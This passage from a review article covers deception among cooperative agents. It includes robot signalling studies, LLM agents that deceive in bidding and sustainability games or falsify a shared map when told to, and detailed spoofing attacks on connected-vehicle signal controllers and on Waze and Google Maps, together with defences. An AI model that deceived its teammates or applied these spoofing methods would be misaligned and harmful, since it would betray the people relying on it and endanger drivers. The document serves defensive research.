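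Experiments with much simpler robots had produced a similar result years earlier. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) simulated colonies of ten robots searching for food in an arena that also contained poison. Both sources gave off red light, and the robots could tell them apart only at close range. Each robot could also shine a blue light that the others could see. The researchers bred 500 generations, either from the best colonies or from the best individuals. Robots bred from the best colonies evolved useful signals, such as shining the light near food. Robots bred from the best individuals and grouped with unrelated robots tended to shine it far from the food, which drew competitors away. Their colonies found less food than colonies without blue lights. Evolved controllers produced the same behavior in real robots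 as in simulation, but the researchers did not specify whether they had tested the deceptive ones.

*The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) reports a follow-up simulation in which competing robots evolved to hide the food by shining their lights less when near it. They never hid it completely, because as the light became less informative, other robots responded to it less, so a robot that revealed the food lost less by doing so. The signals reached a lasting balance in which they still carried a little information, unlike the game between drivers, in which honest cars end up ignoring every warning.

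Robots may not always need competition to learn deception. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites earlier work in which reinforcement learning promoted deceptive signals even in cooperative games. The divided grid shows only that a robot does not learn to lie when lying is useless, and lying may still be useful among teammates with a shared goal.

### Retraining the team

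Blumenkamp and Prorok then let the cooperative robots resume training with the greedy robot present. The greedy robot's score in the first coverage task fell from 103.7 to 32.9, less than it had earned when silent. The cooperative robots' score recovered to 60.8, which Blumenkamp and Prorok describe as "on par" with the original team's.

The whole team's total supports the description "on par", at about 337 cells after retraining and 336 for the original team. Taken at face value, the average scores make that description look too generous, because the retrained robots' 60.8 is 9 per cent below the original team's 67.1 and also below the 63.2 of a cooperative team that did not communicate. But if 67.1 and 63.2 are six-robot totals divided by five, the original robots averaged about 56, and the retrained ones did slightly better. In path planning, the retrained robots scored 27.1 against 29.1,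 a small gap compared with the variation between runs.

A harder question is how well retraining works against a liar that also keeps learning. Blumenkamp and Prorok left training both sides together to future work, so their retrained team presumably faced a liar that did not adapt. In *CONSCIENTIA*, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) retrained both sides over ten rounds. In their simulated New York, 150 agents try to reach destinations and 100 others, instructed to mislead, try to talk them into passing billboards. All run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The share of travellers who arrived rose from 46.0 per cent to 57.3 per cent in the last round. Even in the best round for avoiding billboards, 70.7 per cent of travellers passed at least one.

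That second figure probably overstates the effect of persuasion, because it counts every visit to a billboard, whatever the reason. The travellers rejected more than 90 per cent of direct suggestions to visit one. Sinha and colleagues conclude that most of the remaining failures come from delayed or indirect influence, which is harder to train against than a single bad suggestion.

Retraining also recovered only part of the loss in *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (2025). A learned attack on messages cut one team's win rate from 81.2 to 27.8 per cent. Training against attacks, which also taught the team to spread its communication more evenly over its links, raised the win rate under the same attack to 60.4 per cent.

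### Weighing messages by how well they fit together

Mitchell and colleagues designed a defence that does not need training against a particular deceptive robot. It relies on nearby robots seeing overlapping ground, which means their honest messages should agree to an extent that depends on their positions. They use a Gaussian process, a statistical method, to learn how similar two messages should be for a given distance and direction between the robots.

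Each robot compares three explanations for every message it receives. The sender may be truthful, in which case the message should fit those of its neighbours. It may be telling a plausible lie, which describes a realistic scene but not the one around the sender, or an implausible lie, which describes a scene unlike any in training. The robot then calculates the probability that the sender is truthful and multiplies the message by this confidence weight before combining it with the rest. It recalculates the weight at each moment.

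As an invented example, suppose that a robot starts out 95 per cent sure that a neighbour is truthful. It then receives a set of messages that would be 100 times more likely if that neighbour were lying. Its confidence weight becomes

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.05 \times 100} \approx 0.16$$

and the neighbour's message loses most of its influence. The robot does not have to make a final decision about who is lying.

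Mitchell and colleagues sort bad senders by the information they have. A faulty sender has no aim, while a naive one has learned to manipulate its teammates but not to account for a filter. A cautious sender keeps its messages within the normal range in case there is a filter, and an omniscient one has trained against the actual filter. The next table shows how much of the free ground the whole team covered in the first 58 steps, with a median filter included for comparison. This filter takes the middle value of the neighbours' messages instead of adding them up.

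| Team | No filter | Confidence weights | Median filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six cooperative robots | 71.9% | 70.4% | 50.9% |
| Five, plus a naive greedy robot | 44.5% | 64.9% | – |
| Five, plus a greedy robot trained against the filter | – | 56.5% | 55.9% |

Mitchell and colleagues report that a team with a naive liar achieves 64 per cent of normal coverage without the filter and 92 per cent with it. They attribute the remaining loss to the greedy robot exploring poorly, since its messages no longer do any harm. Against a liar that trained with the filter in place, coverage is 80 per cent of normal. The median filter does about as well in that case, but it hurts the team's performance when every robot is honest because it discards most of the useful information along with any lies.

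In a second test, six simulated drones looked at different patches of a photograph and decided whether it showed an aeroplane or a car. They were right 75 per cent of the time when all were honest. A naive liar reduced their accuracy to 50 per cent, no better than guessing, and the filter restored it to 75 per cent. The omniscient liar reduced accuracy to 64 per cent even with the filter.

Like the methods that discard extreme values, the filter has to be set for a maximum number of liars. With eight drones and the limit set to one, accuracy was 77 per cent with one cautious liar and 58 per cent with two. Raising the limit to two brought accuracy with two liars back up to 75 per cent. An attacker could therefore also defeat the filter by using Sybil identities to exceed the limit.

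Mitchell and colleagues left two sources of evidence unused. Their filter uses only messages from a single moment, so it can't detect when a robot contradicts its earlier messages. It also doesn't check whether a robot moves as its messages suggest it will. Adding either check would leave an omniscient liar fewer options.

Some later defences try to repair a malicious message after detecting it. *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (2026) notes that such methods typically add stages of communication, so training and deployment take more resources. It proposes replacing learned lists of numbers with symbols that people can read. A receiver of ordinary learned messages still has little basis for telling a manipulated one from an authentic one, as *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (2026) points out.

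### Physical robots and language models

The closest physical test used movement instead of messages. In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) used ten small wheeled robots that had learned to gather in one place. They trained one robot in simulation to keep the group apart, then ran it in a real indoor arena. It drew one robot away to join it, while the others gathered as usual. Four other attack methods failed to lure any. The experiment shows that a misleading teammate trained in simulation can affect real machines, but this robot was malicious by design, so the result is not evidence that a greedy one would learn to deceive outside a simulation. Physical experiments of any kind are scarce in this field. *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots* (2026) calls real-world examples of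 reinforcement learning for robot cooperation and team competition still elusive.

Two experiments, neither involving robots, suggest that language models may not need training to mislead. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), language-model agents bidding against each other for contracts deceived without being told to. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared what agents in a sustainability game said they would do next with what they then did. The two differed in 44 per cent of cases when the rules did not permit lying and in 65 per cent when they did. Some of those mismatches may be changes of plan or inconsistency, so 44 per cent is best read as an upper limit on deliberate deception.

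Robots have an advantage over agents that only talk, because they can go and check a teammate's claim. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that a robot receiving a claim from another robot, however plausible, should establish who made it, whether that robot has the authority to make it and whether independent evidence supports it. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Lie Rarely, Lie Big*, studied how much effort it takes to gather such evidence. In their simulation, four robots measure every cell of a small area and share the results, and each can use part of a limited budget to remeasure a teammate's cell.

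Honest robots run by a language model re-measured 72 per cent of one teammate's records without being told how much to check, while robots following a fixed program re-measured 35 per cent. When Anand and Pappas instructed a language model to corrupt the map without attracting attention, it did damage but was easy to catch. It falsified nearly every record and set off about ten more alarms per run than an honest robot, even though it had information on how the detectors worked and how many alarms it had already caused. A mathematically designed attack did comparable damage with far fewer alarms, so defenders can't rely on attackers being as easy to catch as the language model. Anand and Pappas recommend setting a deadline for new records and making each robot save some of its budget for checks after the deadline, so that no record enters the map when no robot has budget left to verify it.

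## Vehicles that deceive a traffic-signal controller

A false traffic report usually affects only the drivers who receive it, but a false report to a signal controller can delay drivers whose cars have no radio, because everyone at the junction has to obey the lights. In one simulation, false messages from a single parked car jammed whole approaches to a junction for much of an hour.

### From position reports to green lights

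Conventional adaptive signals count cars with fixed sensors, such as wire loops under the road. Newer designs also use data from connected vehicles, which broadcast their position and speed by radio several times a second. In *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018) studied the best-known of these designs, the Intelligent Traffic Signal System (I-SIG). The US Department of Transportation sponsored I-SIG, which cut total delay by 26.6 per cent in trials at real junctions in Anthem, Arizona, and Palo Alto, California.

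A roadside computer turns the broadcasts into green times as follows:

1. It discards any report from outside the boundaries of the junction.
2. It estimates when each remaining car will reach the stop line, by dividing the car's distance by its speed. A car waiting in a queue counts as arriving in zero seconds.
3. It enters the cars in an arrival table, which has a row for each second from 0 to 130 and a column for each of eight streams of traffic, such as left turns from the north.
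4. It searches for the order and length of green lights that would give all the cars in the table the least total delay. The signal hardware keeps each green between a fixed minimum and maximum.
5. It starts again with fresh reports before the next group of greens.

In an invented example, a junction has two streams of traffic. Each green lasts between 7 and 30 seconds, and changing from one stream to the other takes 5 seconds. While the light is green for the main road, the controller receives a false report of a nonexistent car on that road, 300 metres away and travelling at 10 metres a second.

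| Arrival time | Main road | Side road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 0 | 10 |
| 3 seconds | 1 | 0 |
| 5 seconds | 1 | 0 |
| 30 seconds | 1 (false) | 0 |

Without the false report, the main road's green ends at second 7 and the side road's begins at second 12. The false report keeps the main road green until second 30, although its last real car passed at second 5. The side road's green then begins at second 35, so its ten cars each wait 23 seconds longer, almost four minutes in total.

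I-SIG makes ten cars wait for one, which a planner that minimises total delay should not do. It does this because, by default, it plans only two stages ahead, which gives each stream one green. It first picks the plans that leave the fewest cars unserved and only then compares their delays, so it rejects any plan that leaves out the late car, however much time that plan would save everyone else. If it planned further ahead, it would clear the side road in about 20 seconds and return to the main road at second 37, and the late car would wait only 7 seconds.

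Chen and colleagues call this weakness the "last vehicle advantage". The developers told them they had limited plans to two stages because a plan has to be ready within the shortest green, typically 5 to 7 seconds, and planning three stages took the roadside computer more than three seconds. Without an attack, two-stage plans caused only 6.5 per cent more delay than five-stage plans in the simulations.

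### What one dishonest car can do

Chen and colleagues assume the attacker has one car with genuine digital certificates. The attacker can falsify the position and speed in that car's messages, but can't impersonate other cars or break into the roadside equipment. The car could be parked at a petrol station near the junction instead of being in traffic. The researchers used a commercial traffic simulator because they considered an experiment with real traffic unethical.

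They first took 873 snapshots of simulated traffic, each with about 100 cars, and tried every possible false message on each. With two-stage planning and every car connected, the worst message raised total delay by 68.1 per cent on average. Since I-SIG cut delay by 26.6 per cent in the trials, an increase of that size would make delay 23.4 per cent higher than without I-SIG. With five-stage planning, the worst message raised delay by only 11.5 per cent.

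They then simulated a real junction for an hour at a time, using traffic counts from their own video recording. The attacker now had to choose each false message within a few seconds. The table shows the increase in total delay, meaning time lost compared with an unobstructed drive.

| Share of cars connected | Two-stage planning (default) | Five-stage planning |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.7% | 4.8% |
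| 75% | 61.7% | 181.6% |
| 50% | 64.2% | 193.3% |
| 25% | 46.2% | 133.2% |

Looking further ahead almost solves the problem when every car is connected, but makes it much worse when some are not, because I-SIG must then estimate where the unconnected cars are. It finds the connected car stopped furthest from the stop line, assumes the lane is full up to that point, and allows 6.56 metres per car. A single false report of a car stopped 300 metres back in an empty lane therefore adds about 45 imaginary cars.

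With five-stage planning, the controller can also postpone serving real cars, so an attacker can delay the same cars repeatedly. In the simulation, left-turn queues outgrew their short lanes and blocked the lanes beside them. During the jam on one approach, about 22 per cent of drivers took more than seven minutes to make a trip that normally takes half a minute.

These jams occurred with five-stage planning, which I-SIG's developers did not use by default because the roadside computers of the time were too slow for it. The increases of 46 to 67 per cent apply to the default version. The five-stage results indicate that faster computers alone would not make the system safe.

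Chen and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the planning method, which is reasonable for I-SIG because its code is public, but the methods of many commercial controllers are secret. Huang, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks*, therefore simulated an attacker who observes only the cars' broadcasts and the resulting lights, and learns to predict the lights from the broadcasts. When the learned model ran the signals itself, delay was only 1.5 per cent higher than with I-SIG. Attacks based on the model raised total delay by 19 per cent with one false car at a time and by 23 per cent with up to ten. Keeping the method secret therefore reduces the damage but does not prevent it. Huang and colleagues suggest randomly varying the green times to make them harder to learn, but this would also make the signals less efficient when nobody is attacking.

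### A driver in a hurry and a saboteur

A greedy driver and a malicious one can send I-SIG the same false report. Suppose a driver near the front of a short queue on a side road reports being stopped 300 metres back. The controller infers a long queue and gives the side road more green time, which gets the driver through sooner. A saboteur parked nearby could send the same report to hold up the main road.

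An impatient driver and a saboteur would probably behave differently. The driver lies only about the approach he or she is using and has no reason to continue after passing the lights, while the saboteur picks whichever approach will delay others most and can repeat the attack all day. The simulated delays are for a saboteur, so they overestimate the harm that one impatient driver would do.

With two-stage planning, an impatient driver may not have to lie. A car that really is 300 metres away and travelling at 64 kilometres an hour will arrive in 17 seconds, and the planner will try to keep the light green for it. To claim a much later arrival, a car has to report an unusually low speed, which a defender can check.

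### Checking reports against cameras

Since the false messages carry valid signatures, I-SIG needs evidence that the attacker doesn't control. In *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, Shen, Wan and colleagues propose using the traffic cameras that many junctions already have. But a camera covers only about 90 metres, while the radio receives reports from 300 metres or more, and the most damaging false positions are usually at the far end of the radio's range.

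The detector compares nearby cars' reports with the camera images. For cars further away, it uses a car-following model, a formula for the gap drivers normally leave at a given speed. Starting from the cars the camera can see, it estimates where the next connected car should be, then the one behind that, and so on. It ranks cars by the distance between their reported and estimated positions. It then recalculates the signal plan, leaving out each of the five most suspicious cars in turn, and raises an alarm if removing one would cut total delay by more than a set amount.

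In simulations of Chen and colleagues' attacks, the detector caught every false message without a false alarm when all cars were connected. With fewer connected cars, it caught at least 95 per cent if operators accepted false alarms in 7 per cent of planning rounds with no false messages. The simulated junction had 70 to 140 rounds in a little over an hour, so a 7 per cent rate could mean five to ten false alarms in that time. If operators accepted a rate of only 1 per cent, the detector caught 70 to 79 per cent of false messages. Shen and colleagues suggest combining evidence from several rounds before acting, which would help against a persistent saboteur but not much against a driver who sends false data only once.

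The last step is also more likely to miss greedy drivers than saboteurs, since it looks for cars whose reports cause a lot of delay. It could miss a driver whose lie delays others by only a few seconds. It might also miss a saboteur who knows how the detector works and settles for less damage, but the simulations don't include this case.

### Newer controllers and a different kind of fault

In 2018, I-SIG was being installed in Tampa, Florida, and the US government had proposed making radios compulsory in new cars. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take 25 to 30 years after such a rule for 95 per cent of cars to be connected. I-SIG would therefore spend most of its working life in mixed traffic, where it has to estimate unconnected cars. Xiang, Niu and colleagues (2021) warn in *Congestion Attack Detection in Intelligent Traffic Signal System* that jams caused in this way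 could spread from one junction to the wider network.

Recent work has studied more than delay. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) presents a simulator that includes 76 kinds of attack and traces how false radio messages affect the movements of the cars that receive them. *A Systematic Security Analysis of Traffic Signal Controllers* (Gao and Liu, 2026) reports 17 security flaws in the software of three controllers. Two of the controllers had run in street trials, one in Helsinki in 2024 and 2025 and the other at a junction in Orlando, Florida, before 2014.

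Because of a flaw in the Helsinki software, traffic data could affect safety as well as delay. The program read its table of safety gaps between green lights in the wrong order. As a result, ordinary requests from vehicle detectors in one test gave two conflicting streams of traffic a green light at the same time. Someone allowed to send only detector data could trigger this conflict.

Huang and colleagues had excluded conflicting greens from their threat model because a separate monitor in the roadside cabinet prevents them. Gao and Liu tested the controller software without that monitor. They showed that the monitor may be the only thing preventing conflicting greens, but they did not show that both lights would have turned green on a real street.

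### Fake cars at several junctions

Some cities control neighbouring junctions together, which lets an attacker spread false data among them. *Resilience-by-design in Adaptive Multi-Agent Traffic Control Systems* (Al Mallah, Halabi and Farooq, 2020) simulates a coordinated Sybil attack, in which fake cars appear at several junctions at once. This assumes a more capable attacker than Chen and colleagues do, since they assume that certificates prevent fake identities.

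The researchers began with a model of downtown Montréal in the morning rush hour. Fake cars lengthened the average wait by about 23 seconds at one junction and 34 seconds across three. These junctions had separate controllers, which extend a green light while cars keep coming. To study joint control, the researchers then used an artificial grid of streets, where a program trained by reinforcement learning controlled three junctions. The table gives the average waiting time per trip, calculated from the differences they report.

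| Control of the three junctions | No attack | Sybil attack |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, extending greens for arriving cars | 154 s | – |
| Joint | 102 s | 200 s |
| Joint, with the game-based defence | 127 s | 152 s |

The attack nearly doubled waiting times and more than cancelled the benefit of joint control. Al Mallah and colleagues report that their defence reduced the time lost by 48.9 per cent. This figure must refer to the delay that the attack added, because cutting the whole wait by that much would have removed the attack's effect completely, and they state that the defence did not do so.

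The defence treats the problem as a game in which the attacker chooses roads to fill with fake cars and the controller chooses how far to rely on each road's data. If road $i$ can carry a flow of $\theta_i$ and now carries $f_i$, the attacker has room to add $\theta_i - f_i$ without exceeding what is physically possible. The controller picks weights $\beta_i$ that limit the worst case:

$$\min_{\beta}\ \max_i\ \beta_i(\theta_i - f_i) \qquad \text{with} \quad \sum_i \beta_i = 1,\ \ \beta_i \ge 0$$

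If two roads have room for 10 and 30 more cars a minute, the best weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Multiplying each road's spare room by its weight gives 7.5 for both, so the attacker gains nothing by preferring one road. The busier road gets the higher weight because it has less room for fake cars. The controller calculates average speeds from 75 per cent of the cars reported on the busier road and 25 per cent of those on the other.

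It isn't clear why this defence works so well. The weights for the 12 stretches of road in the simulation add up to 1, so the controller would use, on average, only a twelfth of the reports. Al Mallah and colleagues do not explain which cars it leaves out. If it chose them at random, the remaining reports would contain about the same proportion of fakes as before, and the average speed would hardly change. A simpler defence that used half the cars on every road removed 26.5 per cent of the added delay, so some of the benefit doesn't depend on the game.

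The defence adds about 25 seconds to the average wait when there is no attack and saves about 48 seconds when there is one. Leaving it on permanently would therefore reduce the average wait overall only if attacks were under way more than about a third of the time. Al Mallah and colleagues suggest switching it on when the operator suspects an attack, but it then loses part of its main advantage, which is that it does not depend on detecting one.

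### Automated cars at a junction without lights

If every car drives itself, a junction may not need lights. A roadside coordinator can queue approaching cars and tell each one which others it must let pass. A fake car in that queue makes real cars wait for it to cross. It may also cause a crash if a real car keeps its distance from the fake one and ignores the real car beyond it.

Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2023), in *Trust-Aware Resilient Control and Coordination of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, address both dangers by giving each car a trust value between 0 and 1. The coordinator checks whether other cars that should be able to see the car confirm that it is there, whether its first reported position makes sense, whether its movements are physically possible and whether it obeys the rules of the junction. The trust value of car $i$ is

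$$\tau_i = \frac{R_i}{R_i + P_i + h_i}$$

where $R_i$ is the evidence in its favour, $P_i$ the evidence against it and $h_i$ a constant that keeps trust low until enough evidence has arrived. Older evidence gradually loses weight, and evidence that involves another car counts for less if that car has low trust.

Each check a car passes adds 0.6 points in its favour, and each check it fails adds 1,000, 100, 50 or 1 points against it, in the order given above. Suppose a car has 24 points in its favour, none against it, and $h_i = 1$. Its trust is 24/25, or 0.96, which is above the threshold of 0.9. If it then reports a physically impossible movement, its trust falls to 24/75, or 0.32.

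Normally, each car keeps a safe distance from the car ahead of it in the queue. If the car ahead has a trust below 0.9, the following car also keeps a safe distance from the next one, and so on until it reaches a car that the coordinator trusts. This prevents a fake car from hiding a real one. The coordinator also moves cars with low trust towards the back of the queue, which gives greedy drivers a reason to behave well.

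Ahmad and colleagues distinguish attackers from uncooperative cars, which drive abnormally slowly, perhaps because of a fault. In their simulation, two to eight slow cars raised the average journey through the junction to four and a half to five minutes, without any false data. Giving priority to lanes with fewer slow cars kept the average to 74 seconds or less. The coordinator can do this without deciding whether a car is faulty or hostile.

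The 2023 scheme was vulnerable to small errors in position data. *Secure Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that combined fake cars with changes to the positions that real cars sent and received, too small for an error detector to notice. In simulation, this attack made two cars collide under the 2023 scheme. The paper's revised scheme prevents this by assuming the worst position within the margin of error. In further simulations, it brought travel times during Sybil attacks almost back to normal.

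It also allows for the coordinator mistaking a real car for a fake one. A following car may drive through the supposed fake's position only if its own camera detects nothing there. Ahmad and colleagues prove that this is safe if the camera detects every real car. When they simulated cameras that were 85 to 95 per cent accurate, between 95 and 99.96 per cent of runs ended without a collision. At the lower end, one such mistake in twenty would cause a crash, so the coordinator still has to avoid flagging real cars as fake.

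## Fake vehicles on Waze and Google Maps

An attacker needs a car with genuine certificates near the junction to mislead a signal controller like I-SIG. But a navigation app accepts reports over the internet from anyone with an account, and the phone supplies the position. Researchers have used this to put false traffic jams on the live map of Waze, which had about 50 million users when Google bought it in 2013. An artist did the same on Google Maps with a cart full of phones. These tests used real services instead of simulated ones, though most of the testers tried not to mislead other drivers.

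### How a map turns phones into traffic speeds

The companies keep their exact methods secret, but the basic calculation is simple. *On the Impact of Sybil-based Attacks on Mobile Crowdsensing for Transportation* (Söderhäll, Alimadadi and Papadimitratos, 2025) describes a basic version built for simulated traffic. Each phone reports its position and speed once a second. For every road, the server averages the speeds it receives in each second, then averages those results over the last five minutes. It divides the road's length by this speed to get a travel time and offers each user the quickest route. Commercial services do more than this. Google Maps, for example, predicts travel times with a neural network, and a service can also use records of past traffic.

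The basic calculation gives slow vehicles more weight because they spend longer on the road and send more reports from it. Suppose a real driver covers an otherwise empty kilometre at 50 kilometres an hour, which takes 72 seconds, while a fake car moves along the same road at 5 kilometres an hour for the whole five minutes. The average speed is 27.5 kilometres an hour while both are there and 5 for the rest of the time, or about 10 overall. The server would estimate that the road takes almost six minutes to drive instead of 72 seconds.

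Waze also lets drivers report accidents, hazards and police by hand. *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2016) tested these reports and found that each stayed on the map for about 30 minutes. Drivers who reached the spot could thank the sender or mark the event as "not there". Two "not there" votes in a row removed the report, but a thank-you between them prevented this, so a second fake car could keep the first one's report on the map.

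### A false jam on a university campus

Researchers at the Technion, a university in Haifa, Israel, were the first to demonstrate an attack on Waze using a group of fake cars. *Exploiting Social Navigation* (2014), by Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues, describes how they created a false traffic jam with 15 fake cars. They presented the work at the Black Hat Asia security conference in 2015. A 2013 attack on Waze had required working out how the app communicated with its server. The Technion researchers instead ran the ordinary app on simulated phones and gave it false positions, which the app then reported to the server.

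Their early failures suggest how Waze detected traffic jams. Stationary fake cars did not produce a jam, perhaps because Waze classified them as people who had opened the app but not yet set off. Slow cars did not produce one either, apparently because Waze compared current speeds with earlier ones, and traffic on the campus is always slow. The jam appeared only after the fake cars had driven the same road faster.

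The false congestion lasted about 20 minutes after the cars stopped. Waze changed its recommended route across the campus from a three-minute drive of 1.5 kilometres to a four-minute drive of 1.6 kilometres. The detour was short, but it showed that false speeds could affect the route planner as well as the colours on the map. Manually reporting a traffic jam didn't change the route. It only put a warning on the map and left the driver to decide what to do.

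The researchers had tried to make the cars seem human-driven by starting them at different times and varying how they moved. The jam still appeared when they removed these measures one by one, so Waze did not seem to be screening for automated behaviour.

The researchers chose the campus because it was small and fairly closed off, which limited the effect on the public. It also had many real Waze users, which made the test more convincing than one on an empty road but meant the false jam could have misled some of them.

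### A thousand cars on one computer

Simulating a complete phone for every fake car takes so much computing power that a laptop could run only about ten at once. Wang and colleagues, then at the University of California, Santa Barbara, worked out what messages the Waze app sends and wrote a small program to send them directly. They called the resulting fake cars "ghost riders". Their extended study, *Ghost Riders* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018), reports that one ordinary server ran 1,000 of them with 11 per cent of its memory and 2 per cent of its processing power, and estimates that such a server could run tens of thousands. Getting enough accounts was easy, because another program could register 1,000 in a day.

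To avoid misleading anyone, the researchers used remote roads and worked at the quietest hours, usually between 3 and 5 a.m. for the traffic tests. They scanned the area for other Waze users throughout and stopped if one came close, which happened twice. Their university's ethics board approved the study.

On an empty road, a single slow ghost rider was always enough to create a jam. This held on roads with three different speed limits in Texas, and on 18 more roads in five other US states and British Columbia. The Technion group had needed a more elaborate driving pattern, probably because its campus roads were already slow.

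### How many fake cars outvote real drivers

On a road with real traffic, honest phones contradict the fake ones. To find out how Waze settles such disagreements, Wang and colleagues sent a slow group and a fast group of ghost riders past the same point together and compared the speed on the map with the size of each group. The results fitted this formula:

$$S = \frac{N_{\text{maj}}\,S_{\text{maj}} + N_{\text{min}}\,S_{\text{avg}}}{N_{\text{maj}} + N_{\text{min}}}$$

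$N_{\text{maj}}$ and $N_{\text{min}}$ are the numbers of cars in the larger and smaller groups, $S_{\text{maj}}$ is the speed of the larger group, and $S_{\text{avg}}$ is the ordinary average speed of all the cars. If the smaller group makes up a share $q$ of the cars and travels at $S_{\text{min}}$, the formula simplifies to

$$S = (1-q^2)\,S_{\text{maj}} + q^2\,S_{\text{min}}$$

A group with a third of the cars therefore has only a ninth of the influence. For example, suppose there are ten cars on a highway where Waze shows a jam at speeds below 40 miles an hour. The real drivers travel at 65 miles an hour and the fake cars at 10. The formula gives 56 miles an hour with four fake cars and 19 with six, so Waze shows a jam only with six.

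The rule protects the map well against a few faulty or dishonest phones, but gives an attacker almost complete control once the fake cars outnumber the real drivers using Waze. If 100 cars pass and ten of them have the app open, 11 fake cars are enough.

The evidence for this is indirect, because the "honest" fast cars in the tests were also ghost riders. In one test, three slow cars kept a jam on the map for 50 minutes while two fast ones passed every ten minutes. In the largest, 1,000 ghost riders drove slowly along a secluded Texas highway for an hour, and a jam appeared after five minutes and stayed until the end. One slow car would have been enough to create a jam on that empty road, so the test provides little evidence about outvoting. However, Waze showed no sign of rejecting the reports, even though all 1,000 cars used the same internet address.

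Waze then rerouted the researchers' own test account, but only when it calculated that a detour would be quicker than staying on the jammed road. The tests diverted no members of the public. Whether diverted drivers would cause a real jam elsewhere depends on the roads around them.

Google Maps imported false Waze reports of accidents, roadworks and objects on the road without checking them, and they appeared there after about two minutes. False jams on Waze did not appear on Google Maps.

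### Following real drivers

An attacker could also use the same fake cars to spy on people. Waze showed its users icons of other drivers nearby, and it answered requests about any area, even if the sender claimed to be in another country. Each answer contained at most 20 users, picked at random, but an attacker could build a nearly complete list by asking repeatedly. Each user's record also gave the time the account was created, to the second. This never changed, so an attacker could use it to recognize the same person on later trips.

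Wang and colleagues tested this on one of their own phones and on a simulated car, which they followed to its destination on both test trips. They captured 16 of the 18 positions it sent in downtown Los Angeles and 19 of 20 on a highway.

Over two months, a system built by Ben Sinai and colleagues at the Technion gathered about 200,000 records of roughly 30,000 Waze users in several countries and reconstructed some 20,000 routes. The researchers point out that an attacker who knows where someone lives and works could find that person's username by watching both places on Waze. Changing usernames often would not help much, because a user's rank and length of membership were also visible.

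### What Waze changed

Wang and colleagues tried to alert Waze before they first wrote up their work in November 2014, and eventually reached the company through a contact at Google. A later version of the app sent positions only while the user was driving, shut itself down after a while in the background, and hid the start and end of each trip. These changes cut the location data from a typical user to about a tenth of what it had been. The researchers dated the changes to April 2016 in their 2016 paper, but to October 2015 in their 2018 paper. Waze's documentation described the changes as a way to save energy.

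Attackers could still track people who were driving with the app open. In April 2016, the researchers took their findings to the news outlet Fusion. The day after the story appeared, Waze disabled the social features in old versions of the app and encoded the app's messages to make them hard to read. The researchers decoded the new format within a day and confirmed that their attack still worked.

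Waze began working with the researchers in May 2016. It started requiring confirmation by text message before showing a user any identifying information about nearby drivers, but the researchers got past this with a temporary phone number. Waze had more success when it removed usernames and account creation times from the data, which made it very hard to follow the same person from one trip to the next.

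These measures improved privacy much more than the map's accuracy. A text-message check makes fake accounts harder to create, but does not verify that a car is where its phone reports. Wang and colleagues describe no change to how Waze combines conflicting speeds.

### Ninety-nine phones in a cart

In 2019, the Berlin artist Simon Weckert created the best-known false traffic jam by pulling a cart with 99 phones through the city's streets, with Google Maps open on all of them. He used no fake accounts or false positions. CarAdvice reported in 2020, when Weckert published a video of the walk, that streets changed from green to red on the map as the cart passed.

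Weckert told Android Authority that the idea came from a May Day demonstration in Berlin, where Google Maps showed a huge traffic jam although there were no cars nearby. The slow crowd of people had apparently registered as slow traffic. Weckert needed more than a year to borrow and rent enough phones to reproduce the effect. Others later did it with fewer phones, in one case only 20.

Each phone correctly reported that it was moving along the street at walking pace, so even a perfect check on positions would have accepted the reports. Google wrongly inferred that the phones were in cars. A service could look for other clues. Tom's Guide's *99 smartphones create virtual traffic jam in Google Maps hack* suggested that Google might look for many phones staying unusually close together, but a full bus would look similar.

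Weckert claimed that the virtual traffic would send cars along other routes and could cause a real jam elsewhere, according to The Express Tribune's *Artist creates traffic jams on Google Maps using wagon full of phones*. Waze's behaviour in the earlier tests makes this plausible, but the video of the map changing colour doesn't show that any driver took another route.

Fake users can also make a venue look more popular on Google Maps than it is. *Detecting Mobile Crowdsensing Sybil Attackers via Presence Verification* (Eryonucu and Papadimitratos, 2024) cites the pair's 2022 study, *Sybil-Based Attacks on Google Maps*, as an example of this attack, which places simulated phones in the area. Like a false traffic jam, the attack works because the map counts each account as a person and accepts each reported position as real. Both researchers work at KTH in Stockholm, where Söderhäll and colleagues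 later simulated the effect of fake users on traffic.

### Phones that vouch for one another

Wang and colleagues considered the usual ways to keep out fake accounts, including e-mail and text-message confirmation, puzzles that are hard for computers, and checks on a phone's serial number or internet address. They concluded that a determined attacker could get past all of them. Their own defence relies on phones coming physically close to other people's phones, which software can't do alone.

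It works as follows:

1. When two phones appear to be within about 80 metres of each other, the server tells one to broadcast a random name as a Wi-Fi network.
2. The other phone sends the name it detects back to the server. Since Wi-Fi has a short range, a correct answer is evidence that the phones are close together.
3. The server records a link between the two accounts. If they meet again, the link becomes stronger.
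4. Over time, the links form a network, which the researchers call a proximity graph. Real users have links to many other real users. Fake accounts can easily vouch for each other, but their only links to real users come from phones that the attacker has carried around.
5. The server starts from a few trusted points, such as public Wi-Fi networks at known addresses, and calculates how much trust reaches each account through the links.

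For the last step, the researchers adapted SybilRank, a method for finding fake accounts on social networks. At each round, every account passes all its trust to its neighbours, in proportion to the strength of the links:

$$T_{k+1}(v) = \sum_{u} T_k(u)\,\frac{w_{uv}}{\sum_{x} w_{ux}}$$

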